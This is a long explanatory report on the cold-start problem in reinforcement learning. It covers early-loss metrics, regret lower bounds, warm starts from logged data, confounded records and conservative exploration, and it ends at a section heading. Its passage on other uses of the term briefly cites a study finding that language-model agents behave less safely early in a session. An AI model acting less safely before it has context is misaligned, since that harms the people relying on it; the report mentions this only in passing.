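# The cold-start problem in reinforcement learning and its remedies in critical domains

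## What cold start means and why it matters where mistakes are costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play games above human level, and to control robots, place advertisements and time health prompts on phones. The program starts with no experience, so its first decisions are close to arbitrary, and they stay poor until it has made enough mistakes to learn from. Researchers call this early period the cold start.

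In a video game, a cold start wastes little more than computing time, but in a critical domain, bad actions during learning harm people, equipment or services. The usual remedy is a warm start, in which the program begins from earlier data, a pretrained policy, a simulator or human knowledge instead of from nothing.

### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program that controls the heating of an office building is called the agent, and the building, with its weather and tenants, is the environment. Every hour the agent reads the state (indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time of day), chooses an action (a boiler setting) and receives a reward, a number that its designers base on the fuel burned and the discomfort caused. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Most of the theory assumes that the next state and reward depend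 only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. An environment with this property is called a Markov decision process.

Heating before dawn burns fuel at once and pays off only when the tenants arrive, so the agent has to look beyond the next reward. Designers therefore have it maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now if γ = 0.99. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so an hourly heating agent with γ = 0.95 looks roughly 20 hours ahead.

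Many agents learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that had the correct Q-function for the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest value in each state. In practice it has an estimate, which the method called Q-learning corrects after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

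Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets how far the estimate moves. The update moves the old value toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. This is one cause of the cold start, because the estimate for the next action begins as whatever number the designers chose. Each early update therefore combines one real reward with an arbitrary number, and accurate values spread back through the states only after many visits.

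Other methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems to raise the return. These adjustments are noisy, so engineers often use a learned estimate of value to reduce the noise. This combination is called an actor-critic method, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate (often a Q-function) used to score the actor's choices.

Exploration is another cause of poor early performance. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another is better, so it must sometimes try actions whose value is uncertain. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε, regardless of how bad that action looks. In the overview's example with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration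 instead weights actions by their estimated reward, so it picks the lower-rated action 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. But it depends on the estimates, which are least accurate when learning begins.

In online learning, an agent learns while acting, from data its own choices produce, whereas in offline learning it learns from offline data, a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards. On-policy algorithms can use only data that their current policy generates, but off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that anyone chose, including a human operator, which makes them natural candidates for a warm start. In offline-to-online learning, engineers pretrain the agent on offline data and then let it improve through its own interaction.

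### Measuring the early damage

A learning curve plots an agent's score against how much experience it has. The cold start is the low stretch at the beginning of the curve. In an example with invented numbers, two agents each control the heating in one of two identical buildings for ten weeks. Agent A starts with no training, while Agent B has trained on the old controller's logs. The old controller consistently scores 70 a week, and a perfect one would score 95. The landlord also tracks the hours when tenants are too cold and wants no more than five a week.

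| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score | 10 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| B, score | 65 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A, cold hours | 30 | 24 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, cold hours | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A study that reported only the final score would call the agents equal. The other common measures separate them.

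| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial performance | 10 | 65 |
| First week at or above the old controller's 70 | 6 | 2 |
| Final performance | 90 | 90 |
| Total reward | 555 | 790 |
| Cumulative regret (950 minus total reward) | 395 | 160 |
| Worst week | 10 | 60 |
| Reward lost in weeks below the old controller | 210 | 15 |
| Largest fall from the best score so far | 5 | 10 |
| Weeks above the cold-hours limit | 5 | 0 |
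| Total cold hours | 105 | 19 |

Several of these measures go back to *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of ways to carry knowledge from one task to another. The survey calls the gain in initial performance the jumpstart (55 points here) and describes the drawbacks of each measure. The jumpstart doesn't measure learning. Final performance is hard to establish because it may not be clear that an agent has stopped improving. Two algorithms can also reach the same final performance with very different amounts of data. Time to threshold depends on the choice of threshold. In the example, B leads A by four weeks at a threshold of 70, two weeks at 85 and one week at 90.

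Total reward has a subtler weakness that matters in critical domains. Later gains can offset earlier harm, and the people who gain may not be the ones who were harmed. Taylor and Stone pointed out that a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will eventually collect more reward than a fast learner. If A had settled at 92 instead of 90, its total would overtake B's about 118 weeks after the table ends. A would then count as the better agent, although its tenants spent 105 hours in the cold.

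Theorists prefer to measure regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learning agent earned. Cumulative regret adds up this difference over the whole period, while simple regret counts only the last step. A and B both have a simple regret of 5 points, but their cumulative regrets are 395 and 160. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody running a real system knows the best policy, so nobody can compute the true regret. They add that an algorithm with a proven limit on cumulative regret may still perform very badly early on. How much early loss is unavoidable for any algorithm is a separate, theoretical question.

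When the optimum is unknown, the best known policy can stand in for it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) does this with a normalised regret, which adds up the reward an agent loses before it converges and divides by the score of the best known policy. If 90 is both that score and the level at which the agents converge, A loses the equivalent of 3.8 weeks of full performance and B loses 1.2. In a building with an old controller, it is more natural to compare the agents with that controller. It would have earned 700 over ten weeks, so A ends 145 points behind it and B 90 points ahead.

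An algorithm with a good average or total score can still perform very badly at times. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured these lapses with two ideas from finance. Drawdown is the fall from the highest score so far, and conditional value at risk is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. They applied conditional value at risk to drawdowns and to drops from one evaluation to the next. In tests of five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

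For the cold start, though, these measures can mislead. B's drawdown is 10 points and A's is only 5, because A began near the bottom and had less room to fall. Chan and colleagues also recommend dividing drawdown by the range between an algorithm's starting score and its 95th-percentile score, which widens the gap to about 0.4 for B against 0.06 for A. Drawdown can show that a competent agent got worse, but not that an agent was terrible from the first day. The worst week or the shortfall against the old controller is a better guide to that.

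Harm measured in its own units should be plotted on its own curve. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) adapts the older measures to safety costs. Its "safety jump-start" is how much closer to the safety limit an agent with prior knowledge starts than one without it, and its "time to safety" compares how long agents take to become safe. B starts within the limit, so its safety jump-start is the 25 cold hours by which A initially exceeds the limit, and its lead in time to safety is the five weeks A needs to get under it.

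None of these figures include the time or harm involved in giving B its head start. Taylor and Stone distinguished between counting the time a method spends on earlier tasks and ignoring it as a sunk cost, and found that most of the transfer methods they surveyed ignored it. Whether the head start reduces early harm overall depends on where the prior experience came from. Logs from a controller that was already running would have caused tenants no extra discomfort, but if the data came from an agent exploring at random in another occupied building, the tenants there would have had the cold hours instead.

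### Other uses of the phrase

"Cold start" here refers to the untrained agent, as it does in *Decision Theory-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fast Learning* by Wan, Cho and colleagues (2024). They observe that work on sample efficiency, which aims to make agents learn from less data, tends to ignore the danger of very low performance at the beginning. The two problems overlap but are not the same. A more sample-efficient algorithm might take A from 10 to 90 in five weeks instead of nine, but A would still start at 10.

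The phrase "cold start" is probably more familiar from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) defines it there as serving new users and new items about which the system has little or no information. Reinforcement learning can help solve this problem. In *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier*, Zhao (2025) trained an agent to choose which products to show new shoppers so as to learn their tastes quickly. *STEER* (2023), a paper on rewriting text in different styles, contrasts the recommender problem with cold start in reinforcement learning, where the initial policy behaves very differently from what the reward favours.

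In work on language models, "cold start" has come to mean nearly the reverse. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a "cold start" stage in which developers train a model on thousands of long worked examples before reinforcement learning begins, to avoid an unstable early phase. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) uses the term in the same way, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that about half of the papers it surveys skip the stage. In this report, that stage is a warm start. In a newer usage that involves no training, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents that behave less safely at the start of a session, before their conversation history contains any routine tasks.

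The recommender and untrained-agent senses of cold start overlap in one case, when a health app begins to advise a new patient. Its agent may have learned from thousands of other people but have no data on this one. Gazi and colleagues stress that such an agent has to adapt within a few interactions, however large the earlier dataset.

### Why critical domains make the problem acute

In 2019 reinforcement learning had an impressive record in simulation and a thin one elsewhere. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, put the gap down to nine difficulties:

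1. training offline from the fixed logs of an existing controller
2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. large, continuous ranges of states and actions
4. safety constraints that the agent should never, or almost never, break
5. systems that the agent can observe only in part, or that change over time
6. rewards that are vague, have several parts or must take account of risk
7. operators who want policies they can understand
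8. decisions that must come at the speed of the system
9. long or unknown delays in sensors, controls or rewards

Their 2020 follow-up built eight of these difficulties (all but explainability) into simulated tasks and trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time on them. Combining even mild versions of the difficulties made the agents fail quickly. Each algorithm ran for 30,000 episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. A building that supplied one episode a day would need 82 years to supply that many.

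Four features of real systems matter most for the cold start. The first is that there is rarely a good simulator in which to make the early mistakes, so all the exploring happens on the real system. The 2019 paper gives data-centre cooling plants as an example of a system too complex to model properly. Other systems vary too much for anyone to model each instance. With a good simulator, an agent can make its mistakes before it is deployed. Gazi and colleagues describe an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after doing all its learning, including its crashes, in simulation. Its makers then deployed it as a fixed policy, so it learned nothing further during the races.

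Real systems are also slow, and there is often only one of each. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention control steps that last from an hour to several months, and rewards that arrive months after the decision, as in drug therapy. A hospital cannot run hundreds of copies of a patient in parallel, as a games laboratory can with its environments. Long time steps also prolong the cold start. A hundred bad decisions take seconds on a robot arm but years in a monthly treatment plan.

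Safety limits are another difficulty. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping each of several costs below a set level. Some algorithms respect the limits only once training is over and break them along the way, which is acceptable in simulation but makes them useless for a cold start on real equipment. Offline data give limited help, because violations are likely to be very rare in the logs of a well-run system, and an agent trained on those logs has hardly any examples of what it must avoid. Operators can add a watchdog controller that takes over in an emergency, but the 2019 paper advises against relying on it, and the follow-up warns that an agent unaware of the limits may learn to depend on it.

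Finally, a human operator or conventional controller is usually doing the job already, and its performance sets the minimum for a new policy. The 2019 paper notes that the performance of the first policy often decides whether the system's owners grant access at all. It therefore proposes measuring warm-start performance, the return of a policy trained only on the existing controller's data, before any online learning. In the heating example, B would come close to the minimum, with 65 against 70, but no sensible landlord would let A control the boiler. However, a competent operator keeps the system within a narrow band of good states, so the logs cover few of the states that a learning agent might reach.

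In a January 2026 survey, Gazi and colleagues attribute the current difficulty to two problems: many agents cannot interact extensively with their environment or a faithful simulator of it, and many environments change enough between deployments to require a new round of learning. The second problem means that a cold start can recur. A policy that worked for one group of patients may be a poor starting point for the next, and a few years of change in phones and sensors can alter the variables it reads. When the environment is a person, early mistakes can also end the learning, because someone who gets a run of badly timed prompts may delete the app and stop providing data.

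In this situation, they advise accepting some bias in exchange for steadier early decisions. An agent can pool data from many people, use a simpler model or plan over a shorter horizon. Pooling gives a new user better than random treatment on the first day, but it risks pulling everyone's treatment toward the population average. Pooling works well for users who resemble that average, while others may still get poor early decisions. The 2019 paper recommends measuring performance separately for each group of users, partly for fairness. Doing so would also reveal these differences, which a single learning curve for the whole population would not show.

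## Theory: how much early loss is unavoidable

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can find the good actions only by trying some that turn out to be bad. A better algorithm makes fewer bad choices, but theorists have proved lower bounds showing that no possible algorithm can avoid them all.

### A reward behind one exact sequence

Suppose an agent faces a keypad with four keys and a 20-press code. It earns 1 if it enters the whole code correctly and 0 otherwise. With A actions and H steps, the chance that random play succeeds is 1/A^H, which for this keypad is 1/4²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At one attempt per second, the agent would need about 35,000 years on average to enter the code correctly.

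Q-learning doesn't speed this up if all the Q-values start at zero, because each failed attempt combines a reward of zero with an estimate of zero and leaves the Q-values unchanged. An ε-greedy agent then has no preferred action, so it keeps pressing keys at random. Even an agent that never repeated a failed code would need about 550 billion attempts on average, and no algorithm can do better if the keypad gives no other feedback.

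The task becomes easy if a red lamp lights up after the first wrong press and the agent knows what the lamp means. It can then work out the code one key at a time, with at most three wrong keys per position and so at most 60 failed attempts. This requires deliberate exploration, because an agent that kept pressing keys at random would still need a trillion attempts. Lower bounds measure only the loss that remains when the agent explores as well as possible.

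### The floor for tasks that come in episodes

The standard theory describes a task by four numbers: there are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the agent plays K episodes. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so an episode pays at most H. The rules of the environment may differ from one step of the episode to the next. For such tasks, the regret of any algorithm in its worst environment is at least of order

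min( √(SAH³K), HK )

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Other theorists had already proved this bound when Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it as their benchmark in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. The bound includes the HK term because an agent can't lose more than all the available reward.

The two terms are equal when SAH³K = H²K², which gives K = SAH. With fewer episodes, HK is the smaller term, so the floor grows linearly with K. In the worst environment, the agent then loses a fixed share of the reward it could have earned, whatever algorithm it uses. Beyond SAH episodes, the floor on average loss per episode falls in proportion to 1/√K.

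A task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode reaches this point at 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 episodes. The table shows the floor with the constant factor set to 1.

| Episodes | Total reward on offer (HK) | Floor on regret | Floor as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 100% |
| 32,000 | 640,000 | 320,000 | 50% |
| 128,000 | 2,560,000 | 640,000 | 25% |
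| 800,000 | 16,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 10% |

The true constant is smaller, so an agent would earn some reward in the first 8,000 episodes. But the curve has the right shape, and at one episode a day, a system would take 22 years to reach the end of the straight section.

Suppose that a single combination of state, action and moment leads to most of the reward, and that the layout of the environment limits the agent to testing one combination per episode. There are about SAH combinations, so the agent needs on the order of SAH episodes to find the right one. The keypad without a lamp is an extreme case because its state can only be described by the keys pressed so far, which makes S about 370 billion.

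Extra demands on the agent can raise the floor further, and some exact fairness conditions make the cost exponential.

### Burn-in

A lower bound is a limit no algorithm can beat, but for years theorists had no algorithm that provably matched it at realistic amounts of data. Burn-in is the experience an algorithm needs before its guarantee becomes useful. Theorists usually set this threshold where the guarantee matches the lower bound, according to *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (Ji and Li, 2023).

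UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, has regret at most of order √(SAH³K) + H³S²A. The second term doesn't grow with K, so it eventually stops mattering, but in the example it comes to 320 million points. The total reward available doesn't reach that figure until the agent has played 16 million episodes, so the bound guarantees nothing before then. This upper bound matches the lower bound only after S³AH³ episodes, or 32 billion in the example.

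Zhang and colleagues list such thresholds for seven earlier algorithms. Four of them appear below with their own result, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Episodes before it matches the floor | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Adv (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 32 billion |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 1.3 billion |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 80 million |
| Modified MVP (2023) | none | none |

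The last algorithm is a modified version of Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). It counts how often each action has led from one state to another, uses the counts to estimate the rules of the environment, and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. It then takes the action with the highest total. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, leads the agent to explore states it knows little about.

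A table of transition probabilities has about S² entries for each action, and earlier proofs worked only when the agent had far more than S² samples. The main advance by Zhang and colleagues is a proof that works when the number of samples is proportional to S. Their algorithm matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes, including one.

This removes the excess burn-in but does not reduce the unavoidable minimum. With fewer than SAH episodes, the new guarantee only limits regret to HK, a limit that an agent acting at random would also meet.

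The logarithms aren't small either. The full guarantee multiplies SAH³K by the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 5% and the remaining constant set to 1, the bound in the example doesn't drop below HK until about 750 billion episodes. The theorem establishes how early loss grows with the size of a task, but it doesn't predict the loss of a particular system.

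By the same analysis, an agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. In the example, where an episode's score is at most 20, the agent needs about 3.2 million episodes to get within 1 point of the best score. Zhang and colleagues note that this order is the best possible even for an agent with an ideal simulator that lets it sample any action in any state. Mistakes made in a simulator hurt nobody, but in the worst case the agent needs just as much data.

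### The floor when nothing resets

Buildings and patients don't go back to a fixed starting state every 20 steps. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove a floor for tasks that run on without resets. They count time in single steps, T. They also use the diameter D, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent takes the fastest route. Their theorem is that for any algorithm there is an environment with S states, A actions and a diameter of at most D in which expected regret is at least T/4 for as long as T ≤ DSA/32. (D must be at least four times log S to base A, rounded up.)

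With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100 steps, this stretch lasts 1,250 steps, or about 52 days for a controller that acts once an hour.

The proof builds an environment in which one action is very hard to find:

1. The states form a tree, apart from one good state outside it. In the example, the tree has at least 50 end points, each with 3 candidate actions, so there are 150 candidates.
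2. Exactly one candidate leads to the good state, and it works only with probability 2/D per try, which is 2% here. Every step in the good state pays 1, and everything else pays 0.
3. Until the agent reaches the good state, it has no evidence about which candidate is the right one, and its behaviour can't depend on it. In 1,250 steps it can make only about eight tries per candidate on average, so at least one candidate gets no more than that. The proof picks the environment in which this neglected candidate is the right one.
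4. In general, the agent is expected to try the neglected candidate at most D/8 times. There is therefore at least an even chance that it makes fewer than D/4 tries, and at least an even chance that all of those fail.
5. The agent therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of never finding the good state. If it doesn't, it loses all T points, so its expected loss is at least T/4.

The proof is generous to the agent. Eight tries at 2% each would miss about 85% of the time.

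With a diameter of 20, the theorem covers only 250 steps, compared with 160,000 in the episodic case (8,000 episodes of 20 steps). Part of the gap comes from the constant 1/32, which the episodic figure leaves out. The rest arises because the rules of the episodic task can differ at each of the H steps, so the agent has to learn H tables instead of one.

Zamir and colleagues also show that not knowing a single number can cause large losses. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and earn half a point per step, or it can try to leave, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 1/B. In one version of the environment, the other state gives 1 point per step forever, while in the other version it gives 1 point once and sends the agent back.

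To do well in the first version, an agent has to try leaving about B times. If it is actually in the second version, it loses about 100 points on those tries when B = 200. The agent doesn't know the bias span, which is the largest difference in long-run reward between two starting states. If it knew the span was only half a point, it could stay put and lose nothing, so correct prior knowledge reduces the unavoidable loss.

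### What earlier data can change

In practice, prior knowledge usually comes as records. Hybrid learning combines offline data with online learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, analysed a simple version, in which an optimistic online algorithm treats the offline data as if it had collected them itself. With N₀ recorded episodes and N₁ online episodes, its regret is of order

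N₁ / √(N₀/C + N₁)

compared with √N₁ for an agent without records. They also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no hybrid algorithm does better.

The N₀ recorded episodes are equivalent to N₀/C episodes of the agent's own experience, where C measures how poorly the records cover the policies the agent has to rule out. If C = 1, 30,000 recorded episodes halve the regret over 10,000 online episodes. If C = 10, they reduce it by 12%, and if C = 100, by less than 2%. For environments with finitely many states, the guarantee becomes informative once N₀/C + N₁ passes about SAH², which is 160,000 episodes in the running example. Records equivalent to that many episodes would take an agent past the straight stretch before its first online action.

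Records of excellent behaviour can be nearly useless for reducing early loss. If a log contains only the best actions, it gives no evidence that the others are worse, so the agent still has to try them to be sure. Huang and colleagues found that an agent needs records covering the best policy to end up with a good final policy, but records covering bad policies to keep its losses low while learning.

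They tested this in a small simulated task with 5 states, 10 actions and 3 steps per episode, using 1,000 recorded episodes and 100 repeated trials. Regret was lower when the policy that generated the records was further from optimal. When the records came from the optimal policy, the hybrid agent did slightly worse than an agent with no records at all, because it deliberately tried the actions missing from them.

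This matters in critical domains, where most logs come from competent operators. An agent could copy the operator, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can't determine whether the operator's policy is the best one. An algorithm designed to have low regret in every environment therefore can't rely on copying alone.

*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, by Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), gives a seemingly more pessimistic result for contextual bandits, tasks with a single decision per episode, such as one choice of treatment per patient. In the worst case, the best a learner can do with both offline and online data is of the same order as using only the better source. Since the learner doesn't know in advance which source is better, the paper's algorithm trains one policy on each and spends half of its online rounds comparing the two.

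The two results are closer than they sound. Nguyen-Tang and Arora measure the quality of the final policy, for which Huang and colleagues give an error of order 1/√(N₀/C + N₁), where N₀ is the number of recorded episodes, N₁ is the number of online episodes, and C depends on how well the records cover the best policy. If N₀/C and N₁ are both 10,000, either source alone gives an error of about 1/100, and the two together give about 1/141. This factor of √2 is the most that pooling can gain. Theorists ignore constant factors, though an engineer might well care about a 29% smaller error. But neither paper supports the hope that combining the sources will achieve something that each is far from achieving alone.

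Often the agent inherits a pretrained Q-function instead of the records. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, studied environments whose rules are linear in d known features. They proved that even if every pretrained value is within ζH of the truth, some environments still require on the order of H³d²/ε² online episodes to reduce the average loss to ε, which is no fewer than an agent learning from scratch needs.

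Pretraining can still help with the cold start, because the theorem applies only when the target ε is small compared with the pretrained error, ζH. An agent that always takes the action with the highest pretrained value loses at most 2ζH at each of its H steps. With H = 20 and ζ = 0.001, that is at most 0.8 points out of 20 per episode, from the first day. An accurate Q-function therefore prevents a terrible start, but in the worst case it doesn't reduce the data needed for further improvement.

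Li and Zhang then looked for a condition under which pretraining does make learning more efficient. They assume that each pretrained value is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and that no more than a share ρ of any policy's visits fall at any step where the values are wrong. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each action. Once the whole range lies within β/2 of the pretrained value, that value must be exactly right, and the agent can use it without further exploration.

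The number of episodes needed falls to roughly ε/β + ρ of what the comparison algorithm needs from scratch. With ε = 0.1, β = 1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 15%. In a simulation built to fit the theory, the algorithm had 15.6% less regret than the same kind of agent without pretraining. Real Q-functions are rarely exact, and small errors throughout add a loss that grows with the number of episodes.

### Records with a missing variable

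All these results assume that the records describe the environment correctly. The records often don't, because whoever made the original decisions knew things that nobody wrote down. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of diabetes models built from insurance claims, in which the state is a measure of blood sugar. Kidney function affects both the patient's future health and the doctor's choice of treatment, but it isn't in the state. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder.

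An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Half of the patients have healthy kidneys and half have impaired ones. Treatment X is 10 points better than treatment Y for everyone, but doctors mostly give Y to the patients with healthy kidneys, who do well anyway.

| | X succeeds | Y succeeds | Share of patients given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Impaired kidneys | 50% | 40% | 10% |
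| True rate across all patients | 70% | 60% | |
| Rate in the records | 54% | 76% | |

An agent that takes its initial estimates from the records starts with Y. As new results come in, its estimate for Y falls from 76% toward the true 60%, but never as low as its 54% estimate for X. If the agent always chooses the treatment it rates higher, it will never try X and will keep losing 10 successes per 100 patients.

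An agent with no records could give each treatment to 500 patients, losing about 50 successes, and would then almost certainly choose X. The agent with the records loses as many within its first 500 patients and keeps losing more. In this case a naive warm start is worse than a cold one, and more records of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong treatment.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou propose estimating ranges from the records instead of single values. An analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could have changed the odds of each treatment, and the method computes the worst value each action could have within that limit. These bounds can then warm-start an optimistic online algorithm, which would keep X as an option as long as its range included 70%.

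The limit has to be chosen by judgement because it can't be estimated from the data. In the example, kidney status changes the odds of getting Y by a factor of nine in either direction. A much smaller limit could lead to the naive mistake again, while a very large one would make the ranges so wide that the records hardly help.

Their method also requires the hidden factor to depend only on the current recorded state, not on its own past. A patient's social circumstances, which persist for years, would break this condition. Analysts can test whether the recorded states behave as the method requires, and if they don't, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise collecting better measurements.

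### How far worst-case results carry over to typical tasks

Each lower bound applies to the hardest environment of a given size, and in the bound without resets, that environment is chosen to defeat the particular algorithm. Few real systems make all their reward depend on one action in one state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees.

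Some newer bounds are tighter for easier environments. The regret bound of Zamir and colleagues depends on how random the environment is. If each action always has the same result, regret hardly grows once the agent has learned the rules, but the agent still incurs regret while learning them. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for episodic tasks with an extra term of order SAH², which they show is unavoidable across the class of tasks the bound covers. In the running example, that term is 160,000 points, the same as the floor at 8,000 episodes. A predictable environment therefore reduces later losses much more reliably than early ones.

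The number of states can also be a misleading guide to how much early loss is unavoidable. Ji and Li's example is noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, which has up to 3²⁵ positions, or about 850 billion. If an agent had to learn about each position separately, its minimum loss would be enormous. But a program that treats rotated and mirrored boards as the same has up to eight times fewer positions to learn, and a neural network may find much more similarity than that. In Li and Zhang's linear environments, the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Nobody can say in advance how many features a hospital ward or an office building has, so it's hard to turn these theorems into a number of days for a real deployment.

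Finally, high regret doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is harmed. In the heating example, an agent that copied the old controller would add 25 points to its regret every week forever. A theorist would call this a complete failure to learn, but no tenant would be colder than before. The lower bounds don't rule out an agent that stays close to the old controller and improves on it slowly.

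## Theory: guarantees that hold while the agent learns

An agent that stays close to an existing controller must still try other actions to improve. Conservative exploration limits how much reward it can lose by doing so to a share of what the existing controller, or baseline policy, would have collected. The agent explores only when it can show that the result will stay within that limit.

### Paying for exploration in advance

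Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrated the idea with a fictional company whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. They studied bandits, where each decision stands alone. One of the available actions is the baseline, with a known average reward μ₀. After every round t, the average rewards of the actions chosen so far must satisfy

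μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may lose. The difference between the two sides is the agent's budget. A baseline round earns μ₀ but raises the requirement by only (1 − α)μ₀, so it adds αμ₀ to the budget. A round with an action that earns no reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀ from it.

If the baseline earns 10 points per round and α = 0.1, the agent must earn at least 90% of the baseline's total. Each baseline round adds 1 point of margin above that requirement, and an experiment that earns nothing uses up 9. The agent therefore needs nine baseline rounds for each such experiment. After those ten rounds it has earned 90 points, which is 90% of the baseline's 100. In general, one worst-case experiment requires (1 − α)/α baseline rounds.

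| α | Baseline rounds per experiment | Experiments in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 |
| 20% | 4 | 200 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 |

If a system makes one decision a month, α = 1% allows one such experiment every eight years or so.

An agent doesn't have to assume the worst forever. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, repeats four steps:

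1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each action from the results so far. For an untried action, the range starts at 0.
2. It picks the action whose range reaches highest, which is the optimistic choice.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after playing that action, counting every non-baseline round, past and proposed, at the bottom of its range.
4. It plays the action if this budget isn't negative, and plays the baseline otherwise.

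Step 3 uses the latest ranges, so the loss counted for past experiments shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the agent has tried an action ten times and the bottom of the action's range is still 0. Those rounds count as a loss of 90 points. If the bottom rises to 7, the same rounds count as a loss of only 20, and 70 points return to the budget. Once the bottom reaches 9, the agent can play the action any number of times.

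A simpler method is to play the baseline until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose, then run that algorithm without restrictions, but this leads to much higher regret. For example, with four alternatives, rewards between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a million rounds, the worst-case regret is about 2,000 for an unrestricted algorithm, 2,080 for Conservative UCB and 40,000 for the simpler method, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra 80 doesn't grow with the number of rounds, apart from logarithms. Wu and colleagues also proved that extra regret of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the agent has to meet the constraint only at the end. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, their bound on the extra regret rises from 80 to 1,600. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid that increase.

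Conservative UCB was tested on a simulated task with a baseline action whose mean reward was 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. Each data point averaged about 4,000 runs. With α = 0.1, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted version. A rival that had to satisfy the constraint only in the last round had lower regret, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds, when a cold start does harm.

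The constraint limits the total loss, but not the loss to any one person. In a clinic where each round is a different patient, after nine patients receive the standard treatment, the constraint may allow the tenth to get a treatment that does nothing. The constraint also applies to average rewards, so an unlucky run of results can take the actual total below the required level. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives, assuming that the baseline gives a known, constant reward.

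### How much of the caution is necessary

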